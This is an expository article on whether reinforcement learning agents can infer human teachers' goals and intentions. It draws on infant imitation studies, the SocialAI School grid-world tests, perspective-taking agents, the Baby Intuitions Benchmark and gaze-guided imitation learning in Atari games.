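# Can reinforcement learning agents understand the goals and intentions of human teachers?

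## What a human teacher gives a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. People can speed this up by demonstrating the task, looking at the things that matter, praising, correcting, pointing, and giving instructions. An agent that learns well from a person may have worked out what the person is trying to do, or it may only have adjusted its behaviour to the signals it received. The two can look identical from the outside.

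For example, a person may want to teach a robot to put a cup on a shelf. She picks the cup up from the table, carries it towards the shelf, and drops it a few centimetres short. The robot watches her, then gets its own turn with another cup.

A robot that copies movements lifts the cup, carries it along the same path and opens its gripper at the same point, so the second cup falls too. A robot that copies results aims for the state in which the demonstration ended, a cup on the floor, and may push the cup off the table if that is quicker. Only a robot that understands the intention puts the cup on the shelf, which it has never seen anyone do. Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, distinguishes the same three ways of learning in young children: they may mimic an actor's movements, emulate the outcome in their own way, or imitate the intentional action as a whole. When an adult's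 attempt fails, eighteen-month-olds often imitate the intended action. If the demonstration had succeeded, all three robots would have finished with a cup on the shelf, and nobody could have told them apart from the result.

### The cup as a reinforcement learning problem

The standard formulation, set out in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides the task into steps. At each step $t$ the robot is in a state $S_t$, which includes the positions of the cup, the arm and the shelf. It takes an action $A_t$, such as raising the arm a little or opening the gripper. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number set by the reward function. For the cup, the reward could be 1 at the step when the cup comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at every other step. Nobody tells the robot which action is right, so it has to try actions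 and observe the results, which may come late. For example, a poor grip at the start loses the robot its reward only many steps later.

The robot's aim is to make the expected discounted return as large as possible. The return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, shelving the cup on the fifth step from now is worth $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, and shelving it on the tenth is worth about 0.39. So the robot has a reason to hurry.

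A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return the robot can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Suppose the robot is holding the cup near the shelf, and its policy shelves the cup on the fifth step four times out of five and never shelves it the rest of the time. The value of that state is 0.8 × 0.66, or about 0.53. Most RL methods estimate such values from experience and shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher values.

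In this scheme, the reward function expresses the person's wishes, and somebody has to write it. Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should convey to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Similarly, a robot rewarded for every moment the cup is high off the table might simply hold it in the air.

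In this technical sense every RL agent has a goal, but that tells us very little about whether it understands anyone else's. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) point out in *Understanding and Sharing Intentions* that a thermostat has a goal too, since it measures the room's temperature and acts to bring it to a set value. They study how one creature understands the intentional actions of another, which is a separate ability. A robot could maximise a perfectly chosen reward for shelved cups without registering that a person wanted them there.

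### What the teacher adds

Writing a good reward function is hard, and learning from reward alone is slow. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that an agent may need millions of training samples to play one video game well. Teachers speed up learning in several ways. Most often, the teacher demonstrates the task while the agent records what she does in each state, or only what the scene looks like if the recording is an ordinary video. She can also approve or disapprove of the agent's attempts, which is easier because she doesn't need to be able to do the task herself. The agent can learn from her gaze too, and *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019) builds on the finding that where people look while handling objects strongly indicates what they intend to do. Finally,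 she can point at a shelf or say "put the cup up there".

All of these signals need interpretation. If the teacher says "good" as the robot lifts the cup, she may mean that lifting was the correct action, that it deserves a certain amount of reward, or that it was better than what the robot usually does. Zhang and colleagues describe learning methods built on each of these interpretations, and report that the methods' success depends critically on whether the teacher's feedback fits the interpretation the designer chose. In such systems, much of the understanding of the teacher comes from the designer, before training begins.

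Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. The designer trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each situation, just as one might train a network to label photographs. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, learn in a closely related way. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which in simplified notation is

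$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations, $o$ is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors register, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ is the stretch of movement that followed in the demonstration, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated movement. The formula has no term for the teacher's goal, and a policy cloned from the dropped cup would learn to let go in mid-air. Depending on the network, training may still produce a representation of the goal, because in a kitchen with both a shelf and a sink, a network predicts the next movement better if it has inferred where the cup is going.

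Intrinsic motivation is reward that an agent generates for itself, for example for novelty or progress in learning. A robot with this kind of reward might spend an afternoon stacking, tipping and dropping cups with no teacher in the room. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) compare it to the free play of children, who tend to choose goals that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. The reward contains no information about the teacher, but an agent that already sets and pursues its own goals can adopt a teacher's goals too. Sigaud and colleagues propose that teachers should influence which goals such an agent represents and selects.

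Many of the systems that people teach are not strictly RL agents. They learn by imitation, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the RL problem without the reward function. Behavioural cloning does without a reward function entirely, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer one that would explain the teacher's behaviour. Many other systems learn first by imitation and then from reward. Both kinds of training adjust a policy until it scores well, either on agreement with the teacher or on reward. A policy can score well with a rich model of the teacher or with none, so neither kind of training guarantees that the agent understands the teacher. Sigaud and colleagues reviewed RL agents that learn interactively from people and concluded that they were sensitive to social signals but did not model the tutor.

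### Goal, intention and communicative intention

"What the teacher is trying to do" covers several things, and a robot could get one right and miss another.

The teacher's goal is the outcome she wants, which here is the cup being on the shelf. Her intention is that goal plus her chosen plan for reaching it, such as carrying the cup by its handle in her right hand. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as elements of partial plans. An intention also involves commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), it is more than a person's strongest desire. The teacher may want to sit down much more than she wants a tidy kitchen and still be set on shelving the cup. According to the same entry, saying that someone is doing something does not imply that they will succeed, so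 it is true that she was putting the cup on the shelf even though it never got there.

Movements alone don't reveal a teacher's goal or intention. She could be reaching towards a shelf to tidy up, display a favourite cup, or keep it away from a toddler, and each of these is a means to some further goal. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues list direction of gaze, signs of effort, and the reaction afterwards as clues. The reaction is typically disappointment when an attempt fails and surprise when an accident happens. They also offer a test for whether the manner of an action is part of the goal. If someone else puts the cup on the shelf first, the teacher will be pleased if she only wanted it there and annoyed if she wanted to do it herself.

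A robot that imitates a person has to judge which parts of the action to copy. Carpenter and Call (2007), in *The question of 'what to imitate'*, imagine an actor who pushes a lever with his foot. If his arms are free, using his foot may be part of what he intends, and the robot should perhaps use its foot too. If his arms are broken, the robot can use its hands.

Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2009), in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program. Their simulated observer scores every available action in three ways and adds up the results:

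$$Q_{out} = \lambda_B Q_B + \lambda_E Q_E + \lambda_I Q_I$$

$Q_B$ favours actions that use the least energy. $Q_E$ favours the shortest route to the final state of the demonstration, which for the dropped cup would be the floor. For $Q_I$, the program calculates how probable each possible goal would make the behaviour it observed, and favours actions that serve the most probable goal. The three weights add up to one, and changing them can shift the program from copying results to copying intentions. Suppose two actions, A and B, lead equally well to the same state, and the demonstrator picks A. The program infers that she wanted to reach that state by doing A, since she could have done B. If B had been unavailable, her choice of A would not be evidence that doing A was part of her goal. Lopes and colleagues caution that when the program infers that an action was itself the goal, it may copy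 the action without understanding any deeper purpose.

A communicative intention is the teacher's intention that the learner recognise what she is trying to convey. Someone who shelves a cup while tidying has a goal and an intention, but does not care whether the robot notices either. Someone who catches the robot's eye, says "watch" and lifts the cup slowly wants the robot to see that she is showing it something. Csibra (2010), in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, argues that a learner can recognise that someone is trying to communicate before it knows the content, as we do when a foreigner addresses us in a language we do not speak. He adds that signals such as eye contact could work as a simple code, which the learner could respond to without inferring anything about minds. We should therefore be cautious about robots that respond to being looked at, because a robot could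 treat eye contact as a cue to start recording without knowing what the lesson is about.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that an agent understands its teacher comes in three grades.

Success at the taught task is the weakest evidence that an agent understands its teacher's goal. A robot that shelves cups after watching people do it has learned something useful, but a policy that only copies the demonstrated actions can also succeed, and so can one that relies on the colour of the shelf.

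It is stronger evidence if the agent's internal activity carries information about the teacher's goal. Researchers can check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a given fact from a network's activity. If a probe can predict from the robot's network, halfway through the demonstration, that the cup is going to the shelf and not the sink, then the network contains that information. But this may only be because the camera image shows the teacher's arm extended towards the shelf and the network preserves the image, whether or not the robot's behavior depends on it.

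The strongest grade is correct use, in which the agent acts on the teacher's goal with new teachers, in new settings and after failed attempts. This standard has a precedent in developmental psychology. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues argue that an observer who sees others only as self-moving things can learn what they usually do, but can hardly predict what they will do in new circumstances. In their account, an observer who understands that others pursue goals can predict their behavior in at least some new situations, and one who understands that others choose between plans can do so in many.

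Roboticists have begun to build parts of this standard into their problem statements. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), the robot receives a few demonstrations from different scenes and has to infer their shared intent as a short program. It must then move in a way that satisfies the teacher's true intent in a new scene. This set-up covers new settings but not the dropped cup, because it assumes that every demonstration conveys the intent.

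In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) describe a humanoid that learns from a single video of a person failing at a task. It imitates the person's motion up to what they call the point of no return. After that, a reward for completing the inferred outcome guides the policy to a success that nobody demonstrated. They evaluated the method on six real-life mishaps from the Oops! video collection. It is an impressive answer to the practical problem, though RL in the strict sense is only part of the method. The pipeline as a whole infers the intended outcome, but it then gives the policy a reward for reaching that outcome, so the policy that moves the limbs need not represent the person at all.

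A robot that sees a person drop a cup and then puts it on a shelf might still be relying on habit, since cups often go on shelves. A better test would keep the fall the same but change the destination. If the person drops the cup on the way to the sink, the robot should put it in the sink.

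## Tests of intention reading in children, repeated with artificial agents

Developmental psychologists faced the problem of the dropped cup long before roboticists did. Infants can't say what they think an adult is trying to do, so researchers must infer it from what the infants do next. As with the cup, researchers learn little from a successful act, so they look for cases in which the outcome is the same but the intention differs. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of how dogs react to people, lists failed attempts, accidents, impossible tasks and deliberately unsuccessful attempts.

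### Finishing what an adult failed to do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to perform certain acts. A textbook illustration, Macmillan's *Imitating intentions*, gives the example of a dumbbell. The adult seems to try to pull the ends off, but they stay on. The child then pulls them off, although nobody has shown the child that they can come off.

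Other groups of children saw either the complete act or a control display. These comparisons matter because some children might pull a dumbbell apart for fun, whatever they had seen. In a second experiment, a mechanical device traced the same movements as the person, and the children who watched it did not produce the intended act. Neither the object nor the path of the movement was therefore enough to prompt the act. A sceptic could still argue that children simply prefer to copy people.

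Psychologists still use versions of this test. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* describes one in which the experimenter tries and fails three times to drop a string of beads into a cup, then hands the objects to the child. She does the same with a tube that should slide into a wider tube, and with two cups that should stack. The child gets a point for each act completed.

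A related task uses an accident instead of a failure. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, the experimenter flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", and the box opens to show a fish. The child scores only if they press the button without flapping the top. A robot that copied both actions would also open the box, but it would fail the test.

The age at which children pass depends on the task. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues report in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (2006) that other researchers repeated Meltzoff's result at 18 and 15 months, but not at 12. They point out that a child in this test has to imagine and then produce a result it has never seen, so a younger child may fail even if it understands goals. Hamlin, Hallinan and Woodward used an easier task in *Do as I do* and found signs of goal-reading at seven months.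 An experimenter acted on one of two small toys, and the infants reproduced her goal if her action was clearly directed at one, whether or not she completed it. A robot might likewise work out what the teacher wanted but fail because it lacks the dexterity to do it.

Some researchers think Meltzoff's result has a simpler cause. When two cups are the right sizes, stacking them is an obvious thing to try, and an adult who fumbles with them draws the child's attention to the parts that fit together. A child could then discover the act without considering what the adult wanted. To explore this, Huang, Heyes and Charman added two conditions in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, one that emphasised what the objects could do and another that emphasised how close together the parts were. When they counted only each infant's first action, infants who had seen the full act produced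 more of the target acts.

Meltzoff's mechanical device made the same movements but did not prompt children to complete the act, which partly answers the simpler explanation. That explanation is a greater concern with robots, because a network trained on thousands of household videos that include many stacked cups may complete the stack whatever the person in front of it was attempting.

### Copying an odd action only when the adult chose it

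Another group of experiments tests whether infants take the adult's plan into account as well as her goal. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by bending over and pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands resting on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around her shoulders. The infants got to play with the box a week later. According to Schwier and colleagues, 69% of those who had seen free hands pressed the box with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket. Most of the blanket group pressed the light with their hands, which nobody had demonstrated.

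The usual interpretation is that the infants reasoned about why the adult used her head. If her hands were free, she must have had a reason, so the action was worth copying. If her hands were busy, she had no choice, so an infant with free hands did not need to copy it. Lopes and colleagues built much the same inference into their simulated observer. Gergely and colleagues interpret the result slightly differently, arguing that infants judge whether an action is an efficient way to reach a goal in the circumstances, and need not think about the adult's intentions.

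Other explanations are even simpler. The blanket may distract infants, so that they take in less of what the adult does with her head. Or the difference may arise because infants can more easily match the movement of the adult with free hands to one of their own. An infant who leans over to touch a box with its forehead has to support itself with its hands on the table, as that adult seemed to do.

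Neither explanation fits an experiment by Schwier and colleagues with 32 twelve-month-olds, which involved no blanket and no leaning. An adult walked a toy dog up to the door of a cardboard house, made it hesitate, and then had it leap in through the chimney. The dog moved the same way each time, but the door was locked for half of the infants and open for the other half. When the infants took their turn, the door was always open. Of the 16 infants who had seen an open door, 13 put the dog down the chimney at least once in two trials, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen a locked door.

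The result is weaker than these totals suggest. The groups did not differ significantly on the first trial, and most of the effect came from the second. For the locked-door group, the door had also just changed from closed to open, which could have drawn those infants towards it. Schwier and colleagues defend their richer interpretation by citing other evidence that infants of around the same age respond sensibly to failed attempts, accidents, and an adult's choice of what to look at. Critics can find a simpler explanation for each result, but they usually need a different one each time.

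Recognising an intention can also help infants learn. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* describes a study in which an experimenter let a toy car roll beyond her reach, but close enough to fetch with a nearby rake. Some 16-month-olds only saw her fetch it with the rake. Others first saw her stretch towards the car and heard her say "I can't get it". An editorial, *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, reports that infants were more likely to learn to use the tool if the adult made her intention clear beforehand. This showed the infants the purpose of the rake movements without making those movements easier to copy.

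### The SocialAI School

*The SocialAI school* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt several developmental tests as small computer games for RL agents. It drew on Jerome Bruner's work on how adults structure children's learning and on Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality.

Each game takes place in a single room on a grid. The agent observes the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it and everything anyone has said. It can turn, step forward, use an object, or speak a stock phrase. It earns a reward for eating an apple, and the reward is smaller the more steps it takes to get there. In most of the games, the agent cannot reliably get the apple without a second character, the peer, who acts as a teacher or partner.

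The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, a standard RL method that changes the policy in small steps. Most of them also receive a small intrinsic reward for encountering varied sights or words, which encourages exploration. The peer follows a fixed script, so its gestures don't express a real person's intention, and an agent can at best learn to treat the peer as if it were trying to help.

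#### Pointing

In the pointing game, the room contains two objects of the same kind, such as two boxes, and only one gives access to the apple. If the agent uses the wrong one, both stop working. Once the agent makes eye contact, the peer points to the right one.

Kovač and colleagues trained agents to follow a peer's pointing in tasks with boxes, switches, levers, generators and a marble that had to be pushed. The agents also practised opening a single door with no peer in the room. The test room had two doors and a pointing peer, so the agents only had to combine two skills they had already learned. They succeeded in 95.2% of episodes in the training rooms but only 45.2% in the test room, about the same as choosing doors at random.

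The agents receive the direction of the peer's arm as a number, so poor perception cannot explain this. They seem to have learned rules closer to "if the peer points left, open the left box" than to "the peer is indicating the thing I need". Kovač and colleagues found the same pattern when the peer named the colour of the correct object, or said "hot" and "cold" as the agent moved.

But the agents may have failed because a small network trained from scratch can be unable to combine two skills, whether or not the cue is social. Suppose agents were trained with a lamp that lit up beside the right object, and no peer was present. If they also chose at random between two doors, the problem would be how they generalise, and the result would tell us little about how they interpret teachers. More practice with the same five objects probably wouldn't help, since the agents had almost mastered them.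 Practice with fifty kinds of object might, because a separate rule for each would be harder to learn than one general rule.

#### Swapping roles

People who do a job together usually learn something about each other's part. Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) taught children and apes one role in a joint task and then gave them the other. The children, unlike the apes, learned the second role faster than a control group that had not practised the first.

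Kovač and colleagues repeated this with a game in which one player pushes a marble across the room and the other redirects it to a machine that produces apples. Some agents first learned to redirect the marble after a peer pushed it. A control group, with no peer present, learned to move a marble that was already on the right side of the room, so both groups knew how marbles behave. Both groups then had to learn the first player's role.

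The control group learned it slightly faster. Kovač and colleagues think that the agents with a partner had got used to waiting, while the control group had learned to push straight away. When the researchers added practice in both roles of six other joint tasks, the agents with a partner learned as fast as the control group, but no faster. Broader training therefore made the agents less rigid but didn't lead them to learn the partner's job. They had little reason to learn it, because being able to do it earned them no extra reward during training.

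#### Helping less and less

Scaffolding is Bruner's term for help that an adult gradually withdraws as a child improves. In the hardest version of the game, the agent must make eye contact and say "Help, please" before the peer gives any hints. Agents that started with this version never learned it, but agents that started with a mixture including easier versions, some of which required no greeting, did. They learned fastest when the peer also sometimes fetched the apple for them.

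This shows that the order of lessons matters, but not that the agents understood they were asking for help. They might have learned only that saying "Help, please" produces hints. An earlier and longer version, *The SocialAI School* by Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), shows that agents can also learn the greeting without any scaffolding, reaching a success rate of 97.9% when given an intrinsic reward for hearing new words.

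#### Joint attention and learning by watching

Joint attention requires each party to be aware that the other is attending too. To test for this, Kovač and colleagues had the peer name a random colour before the agent greeted it and the correct colour afterwards. The agent had to ignore what the peer said before the greeting, but never learned to do so reliably. The researchers suggest that the early remarks were too misleading, since with two objects a random colour is right half the time.

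This failure may be an ordinary learning problem rather than one specific to joint attention. An agent could pass with the rule "ignore colours until after the greeting", which requires no awareness of anyone's attention, and the agents didn't find even that rule. An agent that did pass would need further tests to show that it was not just using the rule.

In the imitation game, the peer shows how to use an object, eats the apple, and puts everything back. The agent then has to use the object in the same way. Kovač and colleagues wanted to know whether training could produce an agent that learns from a demonstration within a single episode, with no further training. They tested this with a door, which the agents had never encountered.

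All the agents failed. Those with a large exploration reward paid so much attention to the peer that they neglected the task. Those with a small one worked out each training object for themselves, so they had no need to watch the peer and did not know what to do at the door. A designer who wants an agent to learn from its teacher has to make watching the teacher useful during training.

Larger-scale training can overcome at least part of this limitation. Kovač and colleagues cite Bhoopchand and colleagues (2022), whose agents learned to imitate experts within an episode in complex three-dimensional worlds. But such agents may still only follow the expert's movements, without inferring the expert's goal.

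#### Language models in the same rooms

Large language models are trained on many descriptions of people pointing, helping and asking, so they may not need to learn these behaviours from scratch. Kovač and colleagues described some of the rooms in text and gave six models a few worked examples. With one box and no peer, two of the models succeeded every time. With two boxes and a peer that named the right colour, GPT-4 succeeded in 75% of 20 rooms, and no other model exceeded 25%.

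The researchers then replaced the examples with ones that featured other objects, such as levers and doors, and a single box with no peer. GPT-4's score fell from 75% to 55%, and they concluded that it was choosing boxes at random. But the drop is four rooms out of 20, so the evidence is weak. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and today's models are far more capable. Kovač and colleagues expected fine-tuning or step-by-step reasoning to improve the results. A modern model might well pass this test, but its score would not show whether it had worked out what this particular peer meant or had applied a familiar convention about helpful hints.

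### Knowing what another agent can see

To interpret a teacher's actions, a learner often needs to know what the teacher can see. If the teacher reaches for the wrong cup because a box hides the right one, her reach is poor evidence of which cup she wants.

RL agents have had some success with this. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapted an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee took more food when a dominant one could not see it. The agent earned 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant animal's field of view and lost 1,000 for eating food inside it. After 20 million training steps, the best agent took the food 93% of the time when it was safe and left it alone 99% of the time when it was not.

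The agent did this by combining the dominant's position, the direction it faced and the position of the food. This calculation about lines of sight doesn't require the agent to understand that the dominant knows or wants anything. Labash and colleagues call this "level 0" perspective taking, because it came only after extensive training on the same task. The chimpanzees had no such training and had learned what they needed from ordinary life with other chimpanzees.

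The researchers also trained linear probes on the agents' internal activity. In three of the four types of agent they built, a probe could reliably predict whether the dominant saw the food. Only one type performed well, so some of the other agents carried the relevant information but did not turn it into the right behaviour.

Kovač and colleagues tried a similar game in which the agent must eat the apple unobserved by a peer. Their agent did better than one that couldn't see the peer, but not as well as one that was alone in the room. It was evidently using the peer's position and gaze, though imperfectly.

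### Predicting what someone will do next

The agents so far had to act, but *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, tests whether a machine that only watches forms the same expectations as an infant. Its videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. In one task, a shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap positions. An observer who thinks the shape wants the object should expect the shape to go to the object's new position, while one who thinks the shape likes the place should expect it to return to the old position.

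Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The researchers measured a neural network's surprise by its largest prediction error. A network scores a point if this error is larger for the ending that should be surprising than for the other ending, so guessing gives a score of 50%.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two behavioural-cloning networks and one video-prediction network on thousands of simpler episodes. One of the cloning networks scored only 26.3% on the swapped objects, because it had learned to predict that the shape would return to the same place. The other two networks scored close to 50%, and mostly predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object. The benchmark can't test standard RL agents, because they learn by acting and receiving rewards, and it only lets them watch. The researchers also tried a form of RL that learns from recordings, with a reward they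 designed, and it did about as well as behavioural cloning.

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the videos to 11-month-olds. The infants clearly showed the predicted surprise on only two of the six tasks. They expected shapes to pursue objects rather than places, and they expected shapes to take efficient routes. On the other four tasks, their looking times did not differ significantly, but that doesn't prove they lack the relevant understanding. In the task with a key and a lock, for example, they may not have grasped what the key was for. The networks matched the infants poorly. A hypothetical observer with a surprise score of zero on every task resembled the infants more closely than any of the three networks did.

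A program with the right concepts built in does far better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that models each shape as having preferences among objects and a certain level of efficiency. In the model, the shape picks a goal on each trial according to its preferences and plans a route to it. The program infers the likely goal from the observed route and carries what it learns over to the next trial.

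Suppose the program starts with no idea whether a shape prefers blue or red, and treats this as if it had already seen the shape choose each colour once. After the shape has gone to blue eight times, the probability that it will choose blue again is

$$P(\text{blue}) = \frac{1 + 8}{2 + 8} = 0.9$$

If the shape now heads for red, the inferred goal differs sharply from the prediction, and the program registers surprise. It also registers surprise when a shape that has always moved efficiently takes a pointless detour. When an obstacle makes the blue object unreachable, the program removes blue from the options, so a trip to red is no longer surprising.

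The table gives the percentage of video pairs that each system judged correctly, and whether the infants showed the predicted surprise.

| What the observer should expect | Behavioural cloning (two networks) | Video prediction | Bayesian program | 11-month-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shape pursues an object, not a place | 26.3 and 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 | Yes |
| Preferences belong to a particular shape | 48.7 and 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 | Not clearly |
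| A shape may change its goal if it can't reach the first | 76.9 and 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 | Not clearly |
| A shape stops taking a detour once the obstacle has gone | 94.0 and 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 | Yes |
| A shape uses a tool only when it needs one | 67.0 and 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 | Not clearly |

The Bayesian program represents goals explicitly, and its judgements depend on them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied the concepts of goal, preference and efficiency themselves, and gave the program an accurate model of the grid and the position of everything in it. They acknowledge that supplying all this takes more work as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. The benchmark results therefore show that these concepts are enough to solve the tasks, but not whether a network could learn them from experience. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions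 in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold found that a newer type of network, a video transformer, matched infants more closely than the earlier networks, although it still made errors.

### Child-inspired tests in 2026

Recent benchmarks test more general models on tasks from developmental research. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) turns classic findings about infants and children into tasks for "baby language models", which learn from material such as conversations between children and their caregivers. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares vision-language models with children on a range of cognitive tasks. *BabyVision* (2026) tests basic visual abilities with 388 questions and reports a substantial gap between people and current models. Those questions are not about intentions, but a model that misjudges where a cup is relative to a shelf will have trouble working out what somebody was trying to do with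 the cup.

These benchmarks mostly test a model's answers, but a model can correctly identify what a person meant to do without being able to use that knowledge when it acts. The children in Meltzoff's study had to act on the object themselves after seeing only a failed demonstration. The humanoid that Idrees and Choi trained on videos of mishaps comes closer to this. To match Meltzoff's design, researchers would have to compare the humanoid with a robot shown no attempt and another shown a machine making the same movements.

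## Learning from where the teacher looks

People usually look at an object just before they act on it. When the teacher carries her cup towards the shelf, she normally looks at the shelf before the cup gets there. A robot that followed her gaze could therefore get a clue about where she meant to put the cup, even if she dropped it on the way.

### What a teacher's eyes reveal

Psychologists have tracked the eyes of people making tea, preparing sandwiches and moving blocks. Summarising this research, Saran and colleagues report that people look almost entirely at things the task involves, and that their eyes tend to arrive before their hands. People look where they can get the information they need for the next step, which may not be the most eye-catching spot. Those watching someone else's action also look ahead to where it will end.

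Saran and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the outcome of a demonstration could not reveal the teacher's goal. People wearing eye-tracking glasses showed a robot where to put a ladle. The instruction was either to place it to the right of a yellow bowl or to place it to the left of a red plate, and both led to the same spot between the two objects. On average, people looked longer at whichever object the instruction named. The difference was statistically significant when people moved the ladle themselves and when people new to robots guided the robot's arm, but not when experts guided it. The experimenters had just named the object, which may itself have drawn people's eyes to it.

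If someone moves the bowl and the plate apart, the robot has to know which one the ladle belongs with. Saran and colleagues made an inverse reinforcement learning program favour reward functions that gave more weight to the objects the teacher had looked at longest. They tested the robot's choices in 100 simulated arrangements of the table. Using gaze reduced the reward the robot lost through poor placement by an average of 67% when the program had five demonstrations by people moving the ladle themselves, and by 54% when it had five in which people guided the robot's arm.

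Gaze is a noisy signal, however. In a second task, pouring pasta, people who guided the robot's arm kept glancing at its gripper. They shifted their gaze between objects 12 times as many times as when they poured by hand, partly because guiding the arm took minutes instead of seconds.

### The coverage-based gaze loss

One way to use gaze is to give it to the network as an extra input. Attention-guided imitation learning (AGIL), a method for Atari video games, takes a map of where a human player would look and darkens the rest of the screen. One branch of the network processes the darkened image and another processes the original. The agent needs a gaze map whenever it plays, so a separate network predicts one.

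*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs gaze data only during training. The researchers used recordings of four people playing 20 Atari games in front of an eye tracker. The games paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, which gave players time to look at everything important. The researchers first trained a separate network to predict where the players looked, then used its heatmaps, instead of the raw eye recordings, to train their agents.

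The agent's own network turns the game screen into a grid of activity, with high values in the places it responds to most. The method condenses this into a single map $f$, then rescales it so that all the values are positive and add up to one:

$$f'_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(f_{i,j})}{\sum_{k,l}\exp(f_{k,l})}$$

The gaze heatmap $g$ also adds up to one. The coverage-based gaze loss compares the two maps square by square:

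$$CGL(g, f') = \sum_{i,j} g_{i,j}\,\log\frac{g_{i,j}+\epsilon}{f'_{i,j}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula is a version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It multiplies each term by $g_{i,j}$, so squares the player ignored add nothing to the loss.

Suppose the player looks only at the ball, so that $g$ is 1 in the ball's square and 0 everywhere else. If the network has half of its activity in that square, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If it has nine tenths there, the loss falls to about 0.11. The loss doesn't depend on how the remaining activity is spread over the screen.

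Saran, Zhang and colleagues chose this one-sided penalty after comparing human gaze with the attention of RL agents in six games. Gaze and attention matched best when they came from the same game, but the agents could also respond to parts of the screen that people did not look at. People can keep track of things without looking straight at them, so what they don't look at may still be relevant. The penalty is not completely one-sided, though, because the values of $f'$ must add up to one, and activity elsewhere leaves less for the ball.

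For behavioural cloning, the full training loss adds the gaze term to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[-(1-\alpha)\log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n) + \alpha\, CGL\big(g(s_n), f'(s_n)\big)\Big]$$

The first part trains the agent to press the same buttons as the player, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to gaze. The researchers also tried the gaze loss with two other methods. In behavioural cloning from observation, the agent sees the screens but has to work out which buttons the player pressed. T-REX infers a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, then trains an agent by RL to maximise it.

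Averaged over the 20 games, gaze improved scores by 95% for behavioural cloning, 343% for cloning from observation and 390% for T-REX. These averages are less impressive than they look, because for each method the researchers highlighted the amount of play that produced the larger gain (15, 300 and 30 minutes respectively). One game, Montezuma's Revenge, also accounts for more than half of the 95%, because its score rose from 100 to 1,200. Without it, the average gain for behavioural cloning is about 42%. Still, gaze helped behavioural cloning in 19 of the 20 games.

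AGIL improved on behavioural cloning by only 10% with the same 15 minutes of play, and by 52% with 300 minutes. Saran, Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of AGIL's larger network that received the ordinary picture in both branches and no gaze data. With 300 minutes of play, this version improved on behavioural cloning by 28%, so about half of AGIL's gain may have come from the size of the network.

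The gaze loss taught the agents something about the games. In Breakout, for example, the T-REX network learned to respond to the ball, which is small and easy to miss. The loss also made agents less prone to causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that merely accompanies the right action.

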